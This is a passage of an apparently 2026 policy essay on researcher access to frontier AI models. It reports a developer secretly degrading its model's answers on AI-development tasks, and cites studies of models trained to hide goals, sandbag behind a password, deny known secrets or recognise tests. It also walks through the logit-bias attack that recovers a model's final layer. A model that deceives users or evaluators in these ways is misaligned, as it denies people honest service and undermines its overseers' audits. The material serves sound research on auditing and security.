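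Staff time is probably the scarcer resource. Someone has to negotiate the contract, set up the account and explain odd results. Deep access also requires help from people who know the model well, and they are often building the next one. Between June and early December, Anthropic released at least four more Fable and Opus models, so promising several outside teams 20 working days for each release would keep some engineers busy most of the year.

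Companies also face legal risks. A list of training sources could help authors sue. A researcher with a helpful-only model might produce something dangerous that the company would have to answer for. During the June suspension, Anthropic would have broken a government order by showing Mythos 5 to a foreign academic. The last two risks are good reasons for caution. Fear of copyright claims explains why a company doesn't disclose its training sources, but it gives the public little reason to accept this, since some of the people left uninformed may have a valid claim.

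### How answers reveal a model's size

An outsider can learn some trade secrets with only ordinary API access. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and co-authors recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in API fees. This revealed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token, and is a good clue to its overall size. The team also found the exact width of the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo, but withheld the figure at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost less than $2,000.

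The attack works because of how a language model chooses its next token. Just before the choice, the model has a list of *d* numbers, *h*, where *d* is the width. It multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, *W*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *W h*

The result, *z*, contains one score per token. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens but a width of a few thousand, so it computes its scores from a few thousand numbers, and the scores can't all vary independently.

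In a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, the two numbers in *h* might be *a* and *b*, and the four scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. A new prompt changes *a* and *b* but not these formulas, because *W* stays the same. Someone who collects the scores for many prompts will find that the first two always determine the others, and can conclude that the width is two. For a real model, the attacker collects several thousand lists of scores and counts how many are independent, meaning that no combination of the other lists produces them. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches *d*, then stays there.

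Returning probabilities instead of scores through an API gives the company little protection. The logarithm of a token's probability equals its score minus a constant shared by every token in the returned list. Subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others removes the constant, and the differences follow the same fixed rules as the scores.

OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score, a feature meant to encourage or ban particular words. The attackers added a large bias to a few unlikely tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five. They then read those tokens' probabilities and subtracted the bias. By repeating this, they could reconstruct the full list of probabilities.

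Carlini's team warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features to read hidden scores. The attack recovered only the last layer, far too little to run a copy of the model, but it showed that companies cannot assume output probabilities are harmless.

Many evaluators also want these probabilities, which can expose changes that a company has not announced. Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096 by a similar method, and pointed out that the fixed rules work like a signature, so a change in the signature shows that the model has changed. A company that narrows its API to protect its design therefore also makes itself harder to check. It could avoid this by giving named researchers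 the full probabilities and capping their queries.

### Training a rival on the answers

A developer can distill a strong model without access to its hidden numbers. The developer sends the model a large set of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to respond in the same way. The new model learns from finished solutions, so its developer can skip much of the trial and error that produced them. Lambert assumes that a model's reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because it contains the steps as well as the result.

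At Fable 5's launch price, 16 million answers of a thousand tokens each would cost about $800,000, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese developers partly make up for their shortage of chips. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but cannot by itself let them catch up or overtake it.

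Anthropic and the US government made a series of accusations in 2026:

| Month | Accuser | Accused | Scale alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28 million responses |
| September | US agencies, including the National Security Agency | Six Chinese companies | – |
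| September | Anthropic | Seven China-based laboratories | 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba campaign |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). They average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about what an ordinary heavy user might send, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. Ofonagoro (2026) reported the June accusation in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises the September accusation, in which Anthropic described stolen credit cards and API keys. Anthropic also alleged that some laboratories had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, or bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers.

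Defenders of distillation reply that everyone does it. Anthropic calls the method legitimate and widely used, because developers routinely train small, cheap models on the outputs of their large ones. The July open letter on open weights also defended the method. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported that Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026), other critics point out that Anthropic trained Claude on copyrighted text scraped from the internet before it objected to anyone copying Claude.

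The dispute is about whose model a developer may use and how it gets the answers, so the fact that distillation is common doesn't settle it. A company that distils its own model needs nobody's permission. One that opens thousands of accounts under false names commits fraud whatever it does with the answers, and using stolen credit cards also harms people other than the model's developer. People disagree about the customer who pays full price, uses a real name and trains a competing model in breach of the terms of service. Lambert has little sympathy for American companies that want government action against such customers. The complaint about scraped text has some force here, because the companies defended their own use of other people's work by arguing that learning from it is different from copying it.

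A count of exchanges is also weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because it doesn't show how many ended up in a training set or how much they improved the model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the government nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI sector owes to distillation. Lambert thinks Anthropic's claims lack the detail to be fully believable. He suspects that companies can't stop their models from revealing their reasoning without making them less intelligent, and thinks they would get more sympathy if they admitted it.

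Anthropic now blocks requests for a Fable model's full reasoning and offers a summary instead. This hampers outside evaluators, because the reasoning they need to test for dangerous abilities is also what a rival would most like to train on.

### The hidden limit in Fable 5

At Fable 5's launch on 9 June, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever its filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation switched a request to Opus 4.8. The announcement left out a fourth restriction, which appeared on page 13 of the system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage.

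Anthropic had limited Fable 5's usefulness for "frontier LLM development", the building of the most advanced language models. Its examples were pipelines for the first and largest stage of training, systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. The card stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Some news reports described a secret switch to a weaker model, but according to the card Fable 5 itself would go on answering, only less effectively. Anthropic named three methods:

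- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it works
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of retrained weights

Early prototypes made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, and Anthropic recorded what looked like distress. It reported no increase in apparent distress in the version it launched.

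Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Another figure in circulation, that up to 5% of sessions involved a switch to another model, referred to the filters users could see. The revised card of 11 June contains neither the hidden methods nor the 0.03% estimate. Even 0.03% could matter a great deal to the affected organisations, for whom the limit was not rare. If they sent an average amount of traffic, it would have touched at least 30% of their requests, though the real share was probably lower because AI developers are heavy users.

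*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected much of the reaction, which came within hours. Lambert, who had recently led open-model work at Ai2, wrote that losing access to the best models for his work in this way was appalling, and that it made Anthropic look "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Elsewhere he called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify a monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model to advance the frontier while hindering everyone else, which would widen the imbalance of power.

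The secrecy did damage that an open refusal would not have done. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability, the question was badly worded or Anthropic had interfered. Anyone who tested Fable 5's skill at AI engineering might have measured the interference instead. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, complained that the model was degrading its work on running AI models efficiently, and nobody outside Anthropic could confirm or rule this out. Users also could not report false alarms they did not know about, so Anthropic lost its best source of information about them.

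Late on 10 June Anthropic reversed course. It would treat these requests like those about hacking and biology, visibly switching them to Opus 4.8, and would give API customers a reason for the refusal. The company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports its explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard. They can reword a refused request until it gets through, so the filter has to be broader and catches more innocent requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and quicker to build. This is a real engineering trade-off, but it would justify hiding almost any restriction from customers, and Anthropic had not hidden the ones on hacking and biological weapons, where evasion would be far more dangerous.

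The outcry also supports the case for public disclosure. Nobody outside Anthropic had detected the limit, but a few sentences in a long document ended the secrecy within two days.

### Safety or competition?

Anthropic gave a safety reason in the card. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It had raised the same concern in a risk report in February, so it did not invent the reason just for the launch. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company had also written that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but that it would not pause alone because the least cautious developers could then catch up. Anyone who believes this has a reason not to help those developers.

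After the backlash, a spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) a third reason, reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The spokesperson said the safeguards protect the American lead in chips and in the software that runs them, for example by blocking requests to optimise an adversary's chips.

But the commercial motive is visible in Anthropic's documents. One heading in the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's technical guide, *Refusals and fallback*, defines the cybersecurity and biology categories by the harm a request could enable, but defines this one by whether the request could help develop competing models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public shortly before it launched Fable 5.

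The scope of the restriction fits the commercial motive best. A rule aimed at careless developers would make some exception for careful ones, and a rule aimed at foreign adversaries would make one for American universities. Fable 5's filter applies to the same tasks regardless of who sends them. Anthropic could reply that a filter cannot judge a developer's caution from a prompt, and that even a careful rival speeds up the race. But the first problem also arises in cybersecurity, where Anthropic solved it by vetting people.

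Howard proposed the reverse rule, under which the company with the best model may not use it for frontier research but everyone else may. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That would last only until a rival used the model to overtake the leader. The rule would then apply to the new leader, and the old one would be free to overtake it in turn. The proposal might narrow the gap between companies, but it would not clearly slow AI. It does expose the weak point in Anthropic's safety argument, in which acceleration by others is a danger but Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5 is not restricted.

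Anthropic probably had both motives. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this does not matter much, because a company has every right to refuse to help its competitors and the secrecy was the mistake. That is a fair judgement of the restriction, but how the company labels it still matters, for the reason Ball gave. People accept inconvenient rules about biological weapons because they trust the company's account of the danger, and a company loses some of that trust if it describes a rule against competitors as a safeguard.

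### What the change left in place

The restriction itself is still in place. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists distributed training systems, AI chip design and low-level code for certain non-standard chips among the tasks that Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 may hand to another model, now Opus 5. Including non-standard chips fits the national security reason, since Chinese developers increasingly depend on chips other than Nvidia's.

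Users can now tell when a different model has answered, because the app displays a notice and the API response names the model that produced it. Researchers can therefore discard any answer that did not come from Fable. API customers have to turn on automatic switching themselves; otherwise, they get a refusal. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the filter, but it charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output, so a researcher whose request is wrongly blocked still pays for it. It does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity. Anthropic says false alarms are rare in the machine-learning category and that charging discourages people from testing the filter repeatedly.

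Anthropic has created or promised ways for vetted people to get past the filters on hacking and biology, but it has announced nothing similar for AI research. An academic who wants Fable's help to train a model efficiently, perhaps to study how training goes wrong, can only submit an appeal form or use a weaker model.

### Which objections apply to a vetted researcher?

Most of the commercial case is about access for rivals and the general public, and companies weaken it when they use it to oppose access for everyone. The table separates two kinds of access that companies often treat as one.

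| Objection | Vetted researcher on the developer's servers | Weights released to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn the design | Limited risk, which a contract and query limits reduce | Certain, because the files reveal the architecture |
| Rivals train on the answers | Small risk at research volumes | Nobody can monitor or limit it |
| Other firms sell the same service | No | Yes, unless the licence forbids it and the developer can enforce it |
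| Staff time | A cost for every project | Mostly a single cost at release |
| Computing | The developer or a grant pays | Users pay for their own |
| Copyright claims | Mainly if the researcher sees the training data | Greater if the developer publishes the data too |

Distillation is the clearest case. The February campaigns involved about 2,100 times as many exchanges as the study of medical advice. A limit of 100,000 queries would be more than enough for that study and would make copying on the scale of the February campaigns impossible from one account. The company would also know the researcher's name and employer, which the fraudulent accounts were meant to conceal. A smaller set of well-chosen answers could still help a competitor, but the company accepts a similar risk from every paying customer.

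Trade secrets matter more as access gets deeper. Someone who can read a model's internal activity may learn a good deal about its design, and would still know it after moving to another laboratory, whatever contract they had signed. Secure-access tools reduce this risk by letting researchers take away only agreed results. They don't reduce the demand on staff time, which is a stronger objection to vetted access than to open release. A company with ten good applicants and only two engineers available to support them has a legitimate reason to reject eight. A general appeal to intellectual property would not explain those rejections, which outside funding or a standard research interface would help to reduce.

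The hardest cases are applicants like Lambert, who study how models learn by building open ones. Their discoveries go into models that anyone can download, including Anthropic's competitors, so no confidentiality agreement could satisfy both sides. But to study how Fable behaves, a researcher needs a stable version, a generous query limit and perhaps its output probabilities, none of which requires Fable to help design a training system. A company can therefore let a rival's researchers study its model while refusing to help the rival build its own.

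## Does deeper access find problems that querying misses?

Researchers can already do a good deal with a stable model version and a generous query limit. The case for deeper access depends on the claim that prompting alone misses some serious problems. That claim holds for some problems and some kinds of access. Retraining a model can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and examining its training data can reveal causes that its answers don't. Tools for reading a model's internal activity have a much weaker record so far.

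### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that testers can't try every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Testers therefore have to guess which prompts matter, and they tend to find the failures they thought to look for. A developer who knows the test prompts can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. When testers ask a model to explain an answer, its explanation often doesn't match how it reached that answer.

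Auditors with the weights can compute attacks and retrain the model instead of guessing at prompts. They can also look for evidence that a failure is absent, which no finite number of queries can guarantee without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. A tester who only sends prompts can find no pandering in the answers. Stronger evidence would be that no detector could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, because the model would then have no basis for pandering.

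Information about how a model was trained and tested also helps auditors find problems. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Internal test results let auditors concentrate on what the company has not tested.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always report what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access. But their evidence is mostly a survey of techniques that need weights or data, so it shows what auditors could do with deeper access, not how much more they would find. They also note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. People with no special access to the model they are testing can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box work.

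*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The advantages it lists are that auditors can use the same methods on any model and that the results show how the system behaves in practice, which is what the study of medical advice needs.

### How many clean answers are enough?

A test gives a false negative when it misses a problem. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. A tester who collects 1,000 answers to such prompts has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous ones.

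If the bad answer has probability *p* each time, the chance of getting *n* clean answers in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To rule out a failure rate as high as *p* with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3/*p* answers, all of them clean. A model that failed at rate *p* would have only about a 5% chance of giving that many clean answers in a row.

| Rate of the bad answer | Clean answers needed to rule it out | Bad answers in 10 million requests |
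|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 10 |

At Fable 5's launch price, three million answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $75,000, which a company can afford more easily than a university group. Access to output probabilities can sometimes reduce the number of answers needed.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble those real users send. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger phrase that no test prompt contains, even three million prompts will not reveal the problem.

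### Two games with hidden flaws

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025, with a model that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in the automated scoring of its answers. Three of the four teams found this hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). They had the model's weights and training data, whereas the team that failed could only query the model through an API.

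People often cite this result in favour of deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the query-only team a quarter of the time. The winning teams also had both weights and data, so the result alone can't show which of the two mattered. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI agents can play the game, which makes it easier to repeat.

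Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

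The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using detectors based on the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It mislabelled all three benign models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would classify two and a half correctly on average.

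Retraining was more useful than that score suggests. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Retraining sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This uncertainty matters less to a company that wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because it can use the higher score.

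The blue team could read internal activity from the start, so its defeat is evidence against the reliability of that access as well as of querying. The game also had only one blue team, and the red team had trained the behaviour into the models directly. Taylor and colleagues warn that retraining may work less well on a model that underperforms because of goals it developed on its own.

### Tests that change the model

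The best evidence for deeper access comes from Che and colleagues, who studied 65 versions of a small Llama model in which training had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of test that change only the prompt and six that change the model itself.

The better of two retraining tests matched or beat the best prompt-based test on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private prompt-based test that most of the team had not seen, and retraining matched or beat it on 60. One suppressed model answered 24% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, about the same as guessing. The best prompt-based test raised its score to 38%, and the best test that changed the model raised it to 71%, compared with 70% before suppression. An evaluator who had only sent prompts would have reported that most of the knowledge was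 gone.

All 65 models came from one small model, and a multiple-choice score is a rough measure of danger. The result measures a real risk if the company plans to publish the weights or sell fine-tuning. If customers can only chat with the model, retraining gives a cautious upper estimate that may overstate what they could get out of it. It still gives some warning of prompt-based attacks that nobody has tried. The correlation between the researchers' predictions and the worst attack rose from 0.77 with prompt results alone to 0.83 when they added results from tests that change the model.

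Retraining tests like these need only AL2, the middle level of access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, and not a copy of the weights.

### When querying did as well

The evidence for reading a model's internal activity is weaker. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret, which was a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. In all three settings, the auditor did best by writing the opening words of the model's reply, or of the user's next message, and letting the model continue. Tools that read internal activity also helped, but less.

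AuditBench is a larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the habit. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right.

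With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without internal access, by having a second AI write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools with internal access raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for the models trained most strongly against confessing. One of these tools helped the agent detect a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone, but two prompt-based tools each raised this to 15 of 16.

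The querying in these studies goes beyond what the public can do. Standard APIs don't let users have the model write the user's next message, and a company could block this without withholding any weights. Researchers who need only black-box access may therefore still need a special interface.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule based on up to four of ten facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that were correct.

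| What the model learned to explain | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true rule | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| A false rule | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the best internal tool, one of a family that estimates how much each fact influenced the decision, gained about four or five points. Other popular tools, which list the concepts active inside the network or trace its circuits, added almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly detected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the model used them.

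The best tool's advantage grew to about ten points when the auditor saw only three decisions, and shrank as the auditor saw more. Internal access helps most when queries are scarce, and a company can usually provide more queries far more easily than internal access.

Tests with planted flaws may even overstate how well these tools work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's open model Gemma misdescribed what a short program did in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it. The investigator found thousands of explanations like this by editing prompts, for roughly $1–2 each.

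The researchers then tested whether three tools that read internal activity would help another AI predict the effect of such an edit. None helped, although all three had in games with planted flaws. An auditor can spot a planted secret because it tends to show up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas an ordinary mistake comes from something already in the prompt. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the mistake, but almost never the connection between them.

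This comparison favoured querying because Karvonen and colleagues used only questions that a prompt edit could answer and did not let the tools change the model. The results also vary with the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of clinical models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped auditors find racial bias, but one lowered the score for recovering age bias by 0.21.

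### Separating access from skill, time and data

Many of these comparisons change more than one factor, of which skill is the easiest to isolate. The AuditBench agent did no better with the text-continuation tool alone than with ordinary chat, and in two-thirds of runs it never used the tool. When a second AI wrote the openings for the model to continue, success rose by about 23 points with the same access to the model, far more than with any internal tool.

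Better statistics can also replace some access. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a fairness-auditing method that chooses queries to reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed about a tenth as many queries as ordinary sampling, though it takes a lot of computing. If it worked as well for the study of medical advice, about 760 answers might be enough instead of 7,600.

The effect of deeper access is hard to separate from the effect of extra time. The blue team in the sandbagging game improved after it gained permission to retrain the models, but it also had 80 more hours with models it already knew. Charnock and colleagues do not measure the effect of time, but they expect longer evaluations to reduce both false alarms and missed problems because evaluators can debug and rerun their tests.

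Training data may matter more than weights when someone wants to know why a model behaves as it does. Goodfire, for example, needed it to trace OLMo's harmful answers. But the cause may also lie outside both. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. The firm has the logs and the documents the assistant consulted, so it can check whether someone tampered with those. A regulator who sees only the answers can check neither and has to draw less certain conclusions. If the cause was a corrupted document, even complete access to the weights would not reveal it.

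### How far to trust tools that look inside

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the original activity from it. The description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. But according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activity encodes.

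These descriptions sometimes contain false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that longer training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which the tool had helped explain a model's behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that its tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

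A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, without mentioning this in its answer. More test prompts may not help at all, because the model may recognise those too. Anthropic has therefore looked inside its models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, for signs of unspoken test awareness. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the Sonnet work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an influence on his team's shift towards methods it can check on testable tasks. But when auditors most need a tool for detecting test awareness, they usually have no other way to check its results.

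The unreliability of these tools is a good reason not to let release decisions depend on them, but a weaker reason to keep researchers out. Most of the comparisons above used open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and only work on frontier models can show whether the tools do better or worse there. If companies do all of that work themselves, outsiders will have little basis for judging an internal reading that a company cites as evidence that its model is safe.

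### An experiment that could settle it

A developer could prepare many versions of one frontier model, some flawed and some clean, and randomly assign auditors to four levels of access. The first group could only send prompts. The second could also retrain the model, the third could also read its internal activity, and the fourth would get the training data as well. Every audit would have the same budget of hours and computing, and auditors would practise with their tools beforehand. They would be scored on false alarms as well as discoveries. Anthropic has used a small version of this design to check its own pre-release audit, with three models trained to sabotage work and two benign ones, but that test did not compare levels of access.

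Some of the flaws should be accidental rather than planted. A developer could include old versions of its models whose flaws were discovered only after release, provided the auditors did not know about those flaws. That would show whether deeper access helps with accidental flaws, on which the tools have done worst.

If prompts alone found 40% of the flaws and deeper access found 70%, a standard statistical test would need about 42 audits of flawed models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first phase of the sandbagging game took 32 person-hours per model. At that pace, auditing the flawed models in all four groups would take about 5,400 person-hours, or three people working for a year, and the clean models would take additional time. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 audits per group, which is realistic only for AI auditors.

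If the group that could retrain the model found nearly as many problems as the two groups with deeper access, companies could meet most of the demand for access through an API and keep the model's internals private. If the group with the training data found many more problems than the others, researchers would have more reason to ask for the data than for the weights.

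## Does restricting access reduce harm?

Restricting access has drawbacks for researchers, defenders and customers, so its supporters need to show that it prevents enough harm to justify those drawbacks. In cybersecurity, restriction has made people who rely on open models wait several months at a time for the strongest abilities, but nobody has measured how many attacks those delays prevented. The evidence in biology is thinner, because the best experiments on novices tested models that are now more than a year old.

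### Harm compared with what?

A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock does little harm if the same explanation is on thousands of websites. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

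They judged the research of the time insufficient to estimate this for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also found that people who disagreed about misuse had often studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists and which amount to these questions:

1. Who would do the harm, and how?
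2. How much of it would happen without open models?
3. Which defences already exist?
4. How much does releasing the weights add?
5. How hard is it to defend against the addition?
6. What is uncertain or assumed in the answers?

The choice of baseline can determine whether an open model appears to add much risk. If each developer compares its new open model with the last one, every release may look harmless while the total expected harm grows. Ten releases that each add 5% raise it by 63%. A single developer still has good reason to include its rivals' models in the baseline, because it can't withdraw them. But a government considering a rule for every developer should compare a world with these releases to one without them, and may find a large marginal risk even if each release adds little.

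### A browser attack for $1,000

Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether an open model could exploit that delay. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned published fixes for Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked autonomously in a controlled test, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

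The threat here is a criminal who attacks people before their browsers update. Skilled attackers studied patches long before AI, so part of the risk already existed. The model lets someone with less skill do the same work for a modest sum and repeat it for the next release. How much risk this adds depends on what a human expert would charge and how long they would take. If an expert needs three weeks and the update arrives in two, the model makes possible an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If the expert needs only two days, the model mainly makes the attack cheaper.

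The defence is fairly clear for Firefox, because its makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. That would also reduce the danger from human experts and closed models. Hospital equipment and industrial controls are harder to defend because they may wait months for an update. The marginal risk of the same open model therefore depends on the software it is used to attack, and the Firefox result alone is weak evidence of the average risk.

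### A novice in a biology laboratory

The usual biological threat scenario is a person with little training who wants to make a dangerous virus. Textbooks and the internet already explain a good deal, so a fair experiment compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with or without AI on laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62,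 so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The trial's main result is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

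Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on problems that people solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible if the main remaining obstacle for these novices was physically doing the work rather than knowing what to do. In that case, an evaluator who relies on written questions will overstate the danger from a novice, though perhaps not from a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge.

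Both experiments measured what AI adds to the internet rather than what open weights add to closed models. Nearly 90% of participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If the safeguards stopped almost nobody, an open model of equal ability would have added little for those people. Developers have since tightened their filters so much that a question about protein once triggered Fable 5's. The safety nonprofit SaferAI, however, found that the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. As safeguards on closed models improve, an unguarded model of similar ability adds more to the risk.

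Neither study settles the question for today's models, which are far more capable than those of mid-2025. A person can now ask a model to interpret photographs of a failed experiment or plan the next week of work, which may help with the practical steps that most novices failed to complete in the laboratory trial. It may also help very little, since some skills take repetition.

### How many months restriction buys

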